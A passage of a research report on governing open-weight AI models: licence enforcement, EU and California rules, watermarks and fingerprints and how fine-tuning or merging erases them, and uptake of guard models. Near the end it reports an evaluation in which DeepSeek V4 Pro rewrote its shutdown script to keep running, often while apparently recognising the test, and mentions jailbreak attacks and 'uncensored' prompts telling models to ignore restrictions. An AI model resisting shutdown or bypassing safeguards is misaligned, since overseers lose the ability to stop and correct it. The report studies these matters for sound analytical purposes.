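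Terms that require users to name the model work little better. Lambert says that almost nobody has complied with Meta's rule for Llama or a similar one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. That is Lambert's judgement rather than a count, but a lab could check compliance, since a missing label is easy to see on a public product.

### Banned uses

Both GitHub audits measured licensing paperwork, not whether anyone used a model for a banned purpose. A developer can omit the licence file from a harmless recipe app or include it with a tool for fraud. The nearest evidence on banned uses is 10a Labs' finding of openly malicious applications built on uncensored models. Use policies commonly forbid fraud and malware, but they did not stop the makers of these applications.

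In 2024, Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army, described ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool they had built on an early Llama model. Meta's policy banned military use, but the company could do little more than call the work unauthorised when it learned of the breach.

Days later, Meta announced an exception to the same ban that let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama. The ban had not stopped a foreign military's researchers from using the model, but an American contractor bidding for government work had good reason to want written permission. A use ban can therefore mainly affect the organisations that a lab worries about least.

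### The legal doubt over weights

Copyright protects works that people create. A lab's staff choose the training data and methods, but an algorithm sets the value of each weight. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that US copyright law largely does not protect weights or model output. If they are right, a lab that publishes weights may have nothing to license.

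Suppose Ana accepts a lab's licence, downloads a model and posts a copy elsewhere. Ben then downloads that copy without agreeing to any terms.

If the lab owns copyright in the weights, downstream users need permission to copy them, and they can get it only through the licence. A user who breaks the licence's conditions could be infringing copyright. The lab could then sue for damages, seek a court order to make the user stop, and send takedown notices to any site hosting the copy.

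If the lab has no copyright, it has to rely on contract. Ana agreed to the terms and may have broken them by sharing the model without the licence. Ben never agreed to them, so the lab may have no contract claim against him. Even against Ana, the usual remedy is compensation for the lab's loss, which is hard to prove when the model was free. The loss would be easier to calculate if a large host failed to pay an agreed share of its revenue, so commercial terms are easier to enforce through compensation claims than bans on harmful use are.

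US federal copyright law may also defeat a contract claim, because it overrides some state-law claims that would create similar rights. Henderson and Lemley think recent court decisions may extend this to AI terms. They expect laws against computer intrusion and bypassing copy protection to offer labs limited help. They would prefer that legislators, rather than companies, decide which uses of AI to forbid, partly because broad private terms can discourage honest research and competition.

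Courts have been more willing to enforce licences for ordinary open-source software. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence could be copyright infringement as well as breach of contract. Jewitt and colleagues draw on this line of cases when they describe the law on putting models into applications as relatively settled. But people wrote the software in *Jacobsen*, so the case doesn't resolve the question Henderson and Lemley raise. A lab has a stronger claim over the human-written code it ships with the weights, but a determined user can replace that code.

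Labs have rarely tested these terms in court. Henderson and Lemley found that developers had suspended accounts on their hosted services for breaching their terms, but had not sought damages or a court order. Suspending an account does not affect someone who runs downloaded weights on their own. Jewitt and colleagues wrote in 2025 that litigation had focused almost entirely on whether labs could lawfully use their training data. In October 2026, Lambert described the Muse licence as unproven in court and expected Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

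Labs can act against unlicensed use without going to court. Meta gives an email address for reporting unlicensed uses of Llama. After the weights of its first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown notices to GitHub, which removed a script for downloading the weights. Such notices can work even if no court has ruled on whether copyright covers the weights, because hosting sites have good reason to comply without waiting for a ruling. But copies of LLaMA remained available through file-sharing networks.

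### Companies with something to lose

Large companies handle licence terms quite differently from the average GitHub project. Oracle's *Licensing Information User Manual MySQL HeatWave 9.4.0 Commercial* reproduces the licence for a small Llama 3.2 model included in the database product, a step that nearly all the applications in the GitHub audit left out.

Careful companies may follow stricter rules than the lab wrote. SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide* explains the 700-million-user threshold with worked examples and lists permitted activities. It says that a company that passes the threshold later must notify Meta and negotiate a licence. The Llama 2 licence refers only to the number of users in the month before the model's release. Lawyers advising on a new kind of contract have reason to choose the safer reading, so legal uncertainty can increase a licence's influence on careful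 companies, though it can also reduce it elsewhere.

The best recent evidence of a licence changing corporate behaviour comes from Moonshot. Its earlier licences asked large users only to display the model's name. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3 under a licence that adds a requirement for companies that sell access to models. If such a company and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million in any 12 months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for "any commercial purpose" (Willison 2026). Because the threshold counts all revenue, not just revenue from K3, the blog Interconnected calls it "comically low" and says that almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

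Hosts have negotiated with Moonshot rather than just taking the weights. According to the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT, which cites a Reuters report, the Chinese technology provider Chinasoft International disclosed a revenue-sharing arrangement, and the head of the American host DigitalOcean confirmed a commercial agreement. In late August, Reuters reported that Moonshot was in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over sharing revenue from K3. Outlook Business reported that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the three companies' K3 revenue, and that the parties had not yet agreed on how to audit usage or who would have access to data.

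All of these companies could have downloaded K3 and served it without asking. They had other reasons to negotiate, such as technical help and early access to later models, so the licence may not be the only cause. But the talks were about permission to host a model whose weights were already public, and the clause is the obvious reason to seek that permission. The clause mattered even though it is uncertain whether copyright covers weights, probably because the trouble and reputational damage of a lawsuit would outweigh what a cloud company saved by ignoring it.

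Most other users do not need a separate agreement under the K3 licence. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, reports that the licence exempts internal use and finished products that use the model within particular features. Moonshot can therefore charge a small number of hosts without discouraging the many developers who build applications.

These contracts could give a lab a continuing relationship with the companies that run its model, which publishing weights normally does not. A lab could use such a contract to require usage reports or safety filters. The known terms of the K3 negotiations concern money, data access and auditing, and they show only that a lab can get hosts to negotiate.

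A contract also gives governments more influence. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former US official, who doubts that courts would let the government ban a company from using weights it had simply downloaded, since US law might treat them as exempt information. A signed agreement with a Chinese company looks much more like a transaction that the Commerce Department or sanctions could block. An American host might therefore avoid K3 because of its licence, even if it could accept the price.

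Companies can also respond to a burdensome licence by choosing another model. Lambert thinks the licence is what is most likely to hold back Muse Spark Open, and calls complex terms an unnecessary risk for a lab trying to regain users. But Lambert also thinks licences have not so far decided which models people adopt. Alibaba has released most Qwen models under Apache 2.0, so Qwen's rise and Llama's decline among new derivatives are consistent with developers preferring simple terms. But Qwen also had newer models in more sizes, and nobody has separated the effects of these advantages from the effect of the licence.

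Other labs seem willing to take the risk. According to Exploring ChatGPT, Alibaba was preparing similar revenue-sharing terms for Qwen3.8 Max. If the strongest open-weight models all came with these terms, a host would have fewer free alternatives to switch to.

### Open-source exemptions in the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a lab's duties depend partly on the licence it chooses. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The Act lifts these duties for a model under a free and open-source licence that lets people use, change and share it, provided that the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary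 of the training data.

A separate exemption covers complete AI systems released under such licences, except those that are high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties, such as chatbots that must tell people they are talking to a machine.

A licence can qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions even if it requires users to credit the developer and share derivatives on similar terms. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, limit the number of users, or require a separate commercial licence for particular uses. They leave some room for narrow, proportionate safety restrictions. On this reading, MIT and Apache 2.0 qualify, but the Llama licence probably doesn't because of its user threshold, nor do the Muse Spark Open and Kimi K3 licences because of their hosting clauses.

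The exemption for models also ends once a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion of its parameters for each token. At six operations per parameter, it would reach that level after

10²⁵ / (6 × 42 × 10⁹) ≈ 4 × 10¹³ tokens,

or about 40 trillion. If Meta trained it on more text than that, switching to Apache 2.0 would not have spared the company any documentation under this exemption.

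The exemption is therefore most valuable for smaller models, which many labs already release under permissive licences. It gives labs a modest reason to drop revenue thresholds, although those are the terms that have most clearly led large hosts to negotiate.

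## Can watermarks and fingerprints trace open models and their output?

Watermarks and fingerprints can supply evidence after misuse, though they don't prevent it. A school or social media site may want to know whether a text or image came from an AI model, or a lab may want to check whether someone else's model was derived from its own, for instance to support a licence claim.

*Mark Your LLM* (2025) explains that identifying generated text and identifying a copied model place different demands on a signal. To identify generated text, the signal must appear in as much of the model's output as possible, because the investigator can't choose which output turns up. A signal that appears only in response to certain inputs can be enough to identify a copied model, because the investigator may be able to question the model directly.

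### The green-list watermark

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software running the model uses these scores to pick the next token. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed adjusting the scores just before the choice:

1. The software uses the previous token and a secret key to set a random number generator.
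2. The generator labels a fixed share of the vocabulary, γ, as green and the rest as red.
3. The software adds a bonus, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. It picks a token in the usual way, then makes a new green list for the next one.

A bonus of δ = 2 multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by e², or about 7.4. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green and the model has no preference between tokens, the chance of picking a green one rises from 25% to

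(0.25 × 7.4) / (0.25 × 7.4 + 0.75) ≈ 71%.

Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens, without needing the model. The test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

where T is the number of tokens scored and G the number that are green. Suppose a detector scores 200 tokens, expects 25% (50) to be green by chance, and finds 80. Then

z = (80 − 50) / √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 30 / √37.5 ≈ 4.9.

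If the scores of unmarked texts followed a standard bell curve, about one in two million would score this high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which would give about one false alarm in 30,000 unmarked texts.

Real text doesn't follow the curve exactly. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026) compared the scores of 4,000 unmarked passages with the curve and found a small but clear mismatch. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that the z-test can produce more false alarms than the formula predicts. One cause is repetition. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that uses the full name 20 times gains 20 green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

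The watermark is weak in predictable text, such as a standard line of code, because the bonus rarely changes the choice when only one token makes sense. In a test, the detector caught 98.4% of marked 200-token passages from a small model. Most of those it missed were predictable, often because the model was repeating memorised text.

### Why it fails on downloaded models

The software that picks each token adds the green-list bonus, and anyone who downloads a model chooses that software. A misuser can leave the bonus out deliberately. Ordinary users will usually leave it out by accident, because their serving program may not support it or may have it switched off. The watermark therefore marks almost none of the text generated by people who run the weights themselves, although a commercial host could still apply it.

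Image generators have the same problem. Stable Diffusion's public code added a watermark after the model had made each picture. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) points out that users could turn the watermark off by changing one line of that code.

### Signals built into the weights

A lab can avoid depending on the user's software by changing the weights so that the model produces watermarked output by itself. Gu, Li and colleagues did this by training a student model to imitate a watermarked teacher model in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023). In one version, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities after the green-list bonus was added. In the other, it trained on 640,000 watermarked passages generated by the teacher.

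Both versions worked with Llama 2 7B. For one common green-list setting, unmarked text would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of scoring as high as the student's median passage. The student's signal was weaker than the teacher's, and subtler watermarks were harder to learn. Output quality also fell. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text, rose from 11.8 to between 17 and 20, though most of that increase came from the watermark rather than the imitation.

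Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, add a small amount of random noise to the weights of one layer and keep a record of the noise as the key. To test a text, the lab works out which change to those weights would make the text more likely. If the marked model wrote the text, that change should point in roughly the same direction as the noise. The score is

ψ = (ξ · g) / (σ‖g‖),

where ξ is the noise, σ its size, and g the direction that makes the text more likely. For text written without any connection to the key, ψ follows a standard bell curve exactly, whoever wrote it. This gives GaussMark a firmer guarantee against false accusations than the green-list test has, but each check requires running the model.

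*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) gives every token in the vocabulary a small, permanent bonus or penalty, drawn at random. The detector adds up the values of the distinct tokens in a text. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) edits the model's last layer so that it switches between several green lists according to the meaning of the preceding text. A paraphrase therefore tends to activate the same lists. When another model paraphrased text from a watermarked Llama 2 7B, OpenStamp's detector still caught 91% of it, compared with 55% to 72% for the three older weight-based methods.

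OpenStamp's detector compares how likely a text is under the marked and unmarked models, so the lab has to keep the unmarked weights private and offer detection as a service. The lab can't add the mark to a model whose original weights are already public. The detector's score also has no built-in false-alarm rate, so outsiders would have to rely on the lab's calibration.

Fernandez and colleagues trained an image generator's decoder, the part that produces the final picture, to embed a signature of 48 binary digits in its images. The training took about a minute on one processor. A separate program reads 48 digits from any image and counts how many match the signature. Each digit read from an unmarked image matches half the time, so the chance of at least 41 matches is about 3 in 10 million.

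With a threshold set to allow one false alarm in a billion, the test caught 99% of unedited images, 84% of images cropped to a tenth of their area, and 65% of images that had been cropped, brightened and compressed. These figures don't cover changes to the model.

The researchers also gave each of 1,000 copies of the model its own signature. By extrapolation, they estimated that they could identify the right user out of 100,000 for 98% of unedited images. This wouldn't work for a public download, where everyone gets the same file, but it could help a lab trace images to a tester who had an early copy.

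### Detection after the model changes

Most derivative models involve further training, and many users run compressed copies, so a useful mark has to survive both training and compression. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) watermarked Llama 2 7B using several methods, altered the watermarked models in ways that downstream users commonly do, and generated 100 passages from each version. They set each detector to flag 5% of unmarked text, so it would still flag about 5% of passages if the watermark had disappeared completely.

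| Change to the model | Imitated green list | GaussMark | Christ and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| Even merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% | 93% |
| Merge weighted 70% to the original | 17% | 33% | 83% |
| Maths fine-tuning, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% | 51% |
| Web-text fine-tuning, 500 steps | 35% | 48% | 24% |
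| Web-text fine-tuning, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% | 23% |

The fine-tuning rows are for training all the weights. Training only a small add-on did less damage, and all three methods still scored at least 95% after 2,500 steps of maths training. Each result is based on only 100 passages, so differences of up to about 10 points could be due to chance.

Compression barely affects these marks because it is designed to preserve the model's behaviour, including the watermark, so a lab could expect to recognise text from many repackaged copies. Merging with the unmarked original is a harsh test, because if a lab released only the marked version, most people would have no unmarked version to merge with. Fine-tuning is the bigger problem for labs because ordinary developers do it all the time without realising that they are erasing the marks.

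In newer tests, the loss was greatest in the kind of text a developer fine-tunes for. Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned marked versions of Llama 2 7B on the Alpaca instruction data, then tested two kinds of writing with detectors set to flag 1% of unmarked text.

| Method | Continuations of news articles | Answers to instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated green list | 95% | 9% |
| GaussMark | 78% | 30% |
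| Christ and colleagues' method | 97% | 71% |
| OpenStamp | 100% | 70% |

A developer who fine-tunes on instructions probably wants a chatbot, so the second column is closer to what the chatbot's users would produce. A 1% false-alarm rate is also too high for many purposes. A university that checked 10,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about 100.

*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning on German or maths cut detection from about 98% to 15–25% in that domain and 28–40% elsewhere. The researchers then tried to make the mark survive merging by blending the model with its unmarked original in random proportions at each training step and adjusting the weights so that the blend still produces marked text.

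This extra training raised detection after merging by an average of 25 percentage points with one common merging technique. When the researchers merged a German and a maths version, the merged model was easier to detect than either parent, apparently because merging recovered some of the signal that fine-tuning had weakened. The training took about six hours on eight processors, so cost would not be a serious obstacle for a lab. But fine-tuning alone can still weaken the signal, and the researchers tested the method only on models of 3 and 8 billion parameters.

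A lab might make a watermark survive fine-tuning better by adding it earlier in training. Gloaguen and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models to imitate a watermark on 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. One model learned the watermark from the start of its training. After 2,500 steps of maths fine-tuning, the detector caught 91% of that model's text, compared with 48% for a model marked in the usual way, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. After web-text fine-tuning, the figures were 57% and 47%. Applying this to a large model would be expensive, and nobody knows whether the benefit would carry over.

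The output quality of watermarked models is improving faster than the durability of the marks. *OpenMarkX* (2025) describes a weight-based mark that its detector caught 92% of the time at a 1% false-alarm rate, with perplexity about a fifth lower than under Gu and colleagues' method. Labs now have less reason to reject watermarking for fear of making their models worse, but they still can't count on the mark surviving in derivatives.

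### What a proof of an "unremovable" watermark assumes

Christ and colleagues proved that their watermark is unremovable under certain assumptions. The proof treats the model's adjustable values as a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each token in the vocabulary. The lab moves the point a short distance in a secret random direction. Someone trying to remove the mark doesn't know that direction, and with so many dimensions, a step in almost any other direction does little to undo the shift. Removing the mark therefore requires a change nearly √n times as large as the original. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, √n is about 224, though the proof doesn't specify constant factors.

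The result depends on three conditions:

- The person removing the mark knows nothing about the original weights beyond a bell-shaped guess centred on the marked ones.
- They change only the token bonuses in the last layer.
- The model's quality falls with its distance from the original weights.

Fine-tuning breaks these conditions because it changes weights throughout the model and the training text provides information about good unmarked writing. In the researchers' own experiments, the strongest attack reduced detection to 50% only after text quality had fallen to 0 out of 100. But in Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, 500 steps of ordinary fine-tuning reduced detection to 24% while the text remained fluent.

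Gloaguen and colleagues note that no prominent open model has the component in which this method stores its values, so a lab would have to add one, and an added component is easy to disable. Christ and colleagues accept that no watermark can withstand someone with enough knowledge and resources, who could always train a new model. The proof shows that random interference won't easily remove the mark, which is a much narrower claim than "unremovable" suggests.

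### Testing whether one model descends from another

A model's weights contain far more evidence of its origins than a few paragraphs of its text. Christ and colleagues' method includes a test for investigators who have the weights. The lab subtracts its private original values from the suspect model's values, then multiplies each difference by the noise it planted in that value. The products add up to a large total if the model is a copy, but roughly cancel out if it is unrelated.

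If the suspect model is available only through a hosted service, the lab can use a planted fingerprint. Before release, the lab trains its own model to give an odd reply to a secret phrase, then later sends that phrase to the suspect model. The lab should record the phrase with a third party beforehand. Otherwise, a critic could say the lab had tried thousands of prompts and picked one where both models happened to give the same reply. Further training can also weaken this kind of fingerprint, as it does other trained behaviour.

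Labs can also look for signs of descent that nobody planted. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately have no reason to store the same feature in the same position. The units within a layer could be in any order without affecting the output, and fine-tuning normally leaves their order alone. An investigator can compare two models position by position, then shuffle one model's units and repeat the comparison many times. The probability of a match this close between independently trained models is

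p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as similar) / (1 + total number of shuffles).

If none of 999 shuffles matches as well as the real order, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. This simple version of the test can miss a copy if someone has rewritten its weights in an equivalent form, as researchers did when they retested the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*.

The same test could fill gaps in the family trees that researchers build from Hugging Face records, where many uploaders declare no parent model. But a thousand models form 499,500 pairs, so a test that falsely reports a match once in 1,000 comparisons would add about 500 false links. Reconstructing a tree therefore requires a much stricter threshold than checking a single suspected copy.

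A fingerprint match shows that two models share ancestry, but not which came first. Both could descend from the same public Qwen model, and if its licence is permissive, both developers may have done nothing wrong.

Comparing weights also misses models distilled from another model's output. A text watermark can help trace these models, because they may learn the watermark during training. Gu and colleagues trained a model on watermarked text from Llama 2's chat version, with refusals filtered out. The new model gave harmful answers to 71% of a set of toxic questions, and those answers carried Llama's watermark.

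Because watermarks can be forged, Gu and colleagues conclude that nobody should use one to blame a particular model for a text. Gloaguen and colleagues consider forgery a smaller problem for open-weight models, since anyone can already use the real model to produce watermarked text. Either way, a watermark on a harmful text is very little evidence of whether the lab was at fault.

Casper and colleagues list provenance among the open technical problems for open-weight models. They point out that people often alter and redistribute these models many times, in several countries, which makes it harder to decide who is responsible for harm.

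### Marking duties in California and the EU

California's AI Transparency Act took effect in early August 2026, and the state rewrote much of it within two months. *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the new version, SB 1000, which became law on 30 September and applied immediately. The act previously applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users, but it now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California.

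These providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, as far as technically feasible. The requirement does not cover text. The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. It must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date of creation, and a unique identifier, directly or through a link. Providers must also offer a free tool for checking content.

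Meeting all these requirements through the weights alone would be hard. A signature like Fernandez and colleagues' is the same in every image, so it can't record when each one was made. Software could add the time and date, but a user who runs the model can change that software. How much the act requires of a lab that only publishes weights may therefore depend on how regulators and courts interpret "technically feasible".

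The act also covers companies that license a system from a provider, which must tell them about their duties. If the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has altered the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, including any copies, and to report back. If the licensee doesn't report, or reports that it has done neither, the provider must inform the state's attorney general.

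Providers don't have to monitor licensees, and a lab usually can't identify the people who download its weights. These rules are therefore more likely to affect a company with a signed hosting agreement than an anonymous user. They also give labs little legal reason to search for altered copies, since finding one could trigger the 72-hour deadline.

A 2025 amendment extended the act to sites that host generative AI systems. Starting in January 2027, the amendment as passed bars these sites from knowingly offering a system that doesn't add the required disclosures. This could matter more for open models than the licensee rules do, because most downloads go through a few large sites, which can remove a model even when its maker is unknown.

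The EU's marking duty began at about the same time as California's, as Maxwell (2026) reports in *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*. Unlike California's law, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act also covers text. It requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to make the output detectable as AI-generated in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. Releasing a system under an open-source licence doesn't remove this duty. A company that builds a writing assistant on open weights may therefore have to mark its text, even if the lab put no watermark in the model. It can do so with ordinary green-list software because it controls the service.

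### Open models that carry a mark

Google has watermarked text at large scale in services it runs itself. The marked open-weight language models described in these studies are research copies. Bakshi and colleagues published marked versions of four popular models, but anyone can download the unmarked originals instead. None of the studies identifies a major open-weight language model that its developer released with a working watermark in the weights. A lab could have included one secretly, since only the holder of the key can run the detector, but a school or website couldn't use a secret watermark to check a text.

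## Do the safety tools and hosting arrangements around a model get used?

A watermark can help identify harmful output after a model has produced it. Labs also publish tools that can block such output before it reaches anyone, but these work only if the people who run the model install them. Their effect therefore depends largely on the companies that host and package models for others.

### Tools published beside the weights

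A guard model is a separate classifier that checks a model's inputs or outputs for harmful content. According to *LiteLMGuard* (2025), Meta built the first Llama Guard on Llama 2 and the next two versions on Llama 3, while Google built ShieldGemma on Gemma 2. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard from gpt-oss.

The table compares three guards. It draws on NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, a survey of filters in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), and LM Studio's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, a download page for people who run models on their own computers.

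| Guard | What counts as harmful | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | A fixed list of categories | Text and images |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Sexually explicit or dangerous content, hate and harassment | English text |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Whatever the developer's own written policy forbids | Text |

Labs also supply reference code, fine-tuning recipes, model cards and usage guides. Meta, for example, directs developers who want to customise Muse Spark Open to TorchTitan, a training library. Developers have reason to use this material because it saves them work. A guard model is harder to promote because a developer's product works without it.

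### One request through a guarded service

Suppose a school runs an open-weight model as a homework assistant and checks it with Llama Guard. Mozilla.ai's guide *Llama Guard* explains that the guard accepts either a user's message alone or the message together with the model's reply. A request could go as follows:

1. A pupil types a question, and the school's software sends it to the guard.
2. The guard returns "safe", or "unsafe" with a list of the categories the question violates.
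3. If the result is "unsafe", the software shows a standard message, and the main model never receives the question. Otherwise, the software passes the question on.
4. The main model writes a reply.
5. The software sends the question and the reply to the guard together, since a reply such as "yes, twice a day" means little by itself.
6. The software shows the pupil the reply, or the standard message if the guard returned "unsafe".

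The guard only classifies text, and the school's software does the blocking. The main model works the same without the guard, so a developer who never adds these checks, or later removes them, still has a working product. Casper and colleagues think releasing such filters with open weights could be very valuable, even though users can easily disable them.

An early example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022. Its public code included a safety checker that replaced a finished picture with a black image if it detected sexual content. The checker, like the watermark in the same code, was a separate component, and users soon shared ways to switch it off without affecting the image generator.

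Honest developers may also leave a guard out because it takes extra computation and memory. In the school's system, each question requires up to three model runs instead of one. At 4 bits per weight, Llama Guard 4's 12 billion parameters take up about 6 gigabytes, more than many chat models people run on laptops. Meta also publishes a guard with 1 billion parameters, which would fit more easily.

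False alarms are another cost. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (2025) compared several commercial guards and found that stronger security often made a system less useful. Even a low error rate adds up over a conversation. If a guard wrongly flagged 1% of harmless checks, and a pupil asked 20 harmless questions with two checks each, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%,

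assuming that the errors were independent.

### How many people install a guard

Download counts, the easiest measure of adoption to find, suggest that few people who download gpt-oss also download its guard model. Hugging Face's page for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* showed 5,595 downloads in a month in mid-2026. Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b at over 3 million a month, more than 500 times as many.

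The smaller guard is more popular. A copy of the page for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* showed 59,013 downloads in a month, also in mid-2026. Lambert and Brand's totals for the two gpt-oss models work out at about 11 million downloads a month between their release and late May 2026. Together, the two guards therefore had roughly

(5,595 + 59,013) / 11,000,000 ≈ 0.6%

as many downloads as the models they came from, or one for every 170.

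This ratio is not the share of gpt-oss deployments that have a guard, because the figures cover different months and automated software inflates download counts. One copy of a guard can also check the output of many copies of a model, and some developers use a different guard or a hosted service, such as OpenAI's moderation service or those that Microsoft and Amazon offer their cloud customers. But some people download gpt-oss-safeguard to moderate online forums rather than to protect a language model. A survey of developers, or an audit that sent the same test requests to every host of a model, would measure adoption much better.

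In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet almost every day for a year for machines running the self-hosting program Ollama, and recorded which models each machine had installed. No guard model was among the ten most common.

The tenth most common model appeared about 307,000 times over 362 days, or on about 850 machines a day. The scan found an average of 13,254 machines a day, so no single guard model could have been on more than about 6% of them. Less common guards could raise the total share, and some operators may run a guard on another machine. The scanned machines also accept requests from anyone on the internet, which a careful operator would usually prevent, so the scan probably underestimates how many Ollama users have a guard.

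The third most common model was nomic-embed-text, which converts text into numbers that software can use to search documents. It doesn't chat, so many of these operators had installed it alongside their main model to get a feature they wanted.

Few operators seem to have deliberately removed safeguards. In an earlier scan of 175,108 Ollama machines, SentinelLABS found at least 201 (about 0.1%) with standard "uncensored" system prompts that tell the model to ignore its restrictions. The researchers could see only some of the prompts, and they did not count machines running models with weights altered to prevent refusals.

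*A Different Approach to AI Safety* notes that developers who want a guard often struggle to find a classifier with the behaviour, speed and accuracy they need. ShieldGemma 9B, for instance, supports only English, which rules it out for many products. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run models locally, found that fragmented software made open models hard to learn to use. Each extra safety tool adds to that difficulty unless the serving program includes it.

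### DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without guardrails

Some of the clearest evidence of what these tools can do comes from an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, an open-weight model released on 13 August 2026. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, designed, ran and interpreted the tests itself. DeepSeek paid a fee agreed in advance and could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) describes the evaluation as independent.

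Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports that Concordia ran 36 evaluations, of which 16 tested what the model could do, 13 how it tended to behave, and 7 how well it resisted attacks. They covered hacking, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia tested the model through an API, with and without additional guardrails. It also tested the model's predecessor and three rivals.

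One of the tests of loss of control gave the model a task in a work environment that contained a shutdown script, which would switch the model off when the task was done. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, describes a run in which the model changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and kept working. Without guardrails, the model rewrote the script in 40% of relevant cases. With them, it did so in 12%, a reduction of

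(40 − 12) / 40 = 70%.

Concordia urges caution about this result because the model often appeared to recognise that it was in a test. Faisal reports signs of this in 80% of the unguarded runs. The two rates are therefore weak evidence of how often the model would resist shutdown in ordinary work. The difference between them is more informative, since both come from the same test. But Faisal points out that Concordia's public summary doesn't give the number of cases, so its readers can't judge how much of the difference might be due to chance.

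The guardrails also helped against attempts to get round the model's refusals. When Concordia used attacks that adapted to the model's responses, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the subject. Guardrails raised its scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Concordia rated the model with guardrails at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

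People who download the weights don't get this protection automatically. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes the guardrails as filters on DeepSeek's own servers, and reports that DeepSeek will now test models without them before releasing weights. Suppose a share g of deployments had protection as good as DeepSeek's. If they all faced Concordia's shutdown test, the average rate of rewriting would be

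40% − g × 28 percentage points.

With protection in one deployment in ten, the average would be 37.2%, barely lower than with none.

Installing a standard guard model might not reproduce the shutdown result either. ShieldGemma screens for sexual content, hate, harassment and dangerous material, and a small edit to a script is none of these. A developer could write a rule against such edits for gpt-oss-safeguard, but would have to anticipate them and send the guard a record of the model's actions as well as its conversation.

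The main beneficiaries of such guardrails are companies whose own customers might misuse a product, or whose AI agents might do something unexpected.

### Launch partners and software defaults

A lab can get a safeguard used more widely by getting a few hosting companies to turn it on for all their users. When Meta released Muse Spark Open, it named seven hosts, including Together AI, Fireworks AI and Groq, and seven programs that could run or fine-tune the model, including vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. Running the model at home takes two high-end Mac Studio computers, so most people will probably use a host.

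Before launch, a lab can offer hosts things they want, such as early access to the weights, engineering help and a mention in the announcement. In return, it could ask them to run a guard model or use a particular system prompt. Meta's licence terms for large hosts give it more leverage.

Meta's announcement doesn't mention a guard model or any requirement for hosts to filter requests. It describes extra safety training for the open version, which is a safeguard inside the weights, and much of its discussion of the serving software is about speed. Meta may have privately agreed on safety terms with hosts. The announcement shows that a lab can coordinate many hosts and software projects for a launch, but it doesn't show that Meta used this position to set safety defaults.

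Any influence a lab has over hosts is also limited. Once the weights are public, other companies can offer the model without the lab's help, and customers who dislike a filter can switch to them. Some services, such as OpenRouter, distribute requests among several hosts, so one host's filter could cover only part of an application's traffic.

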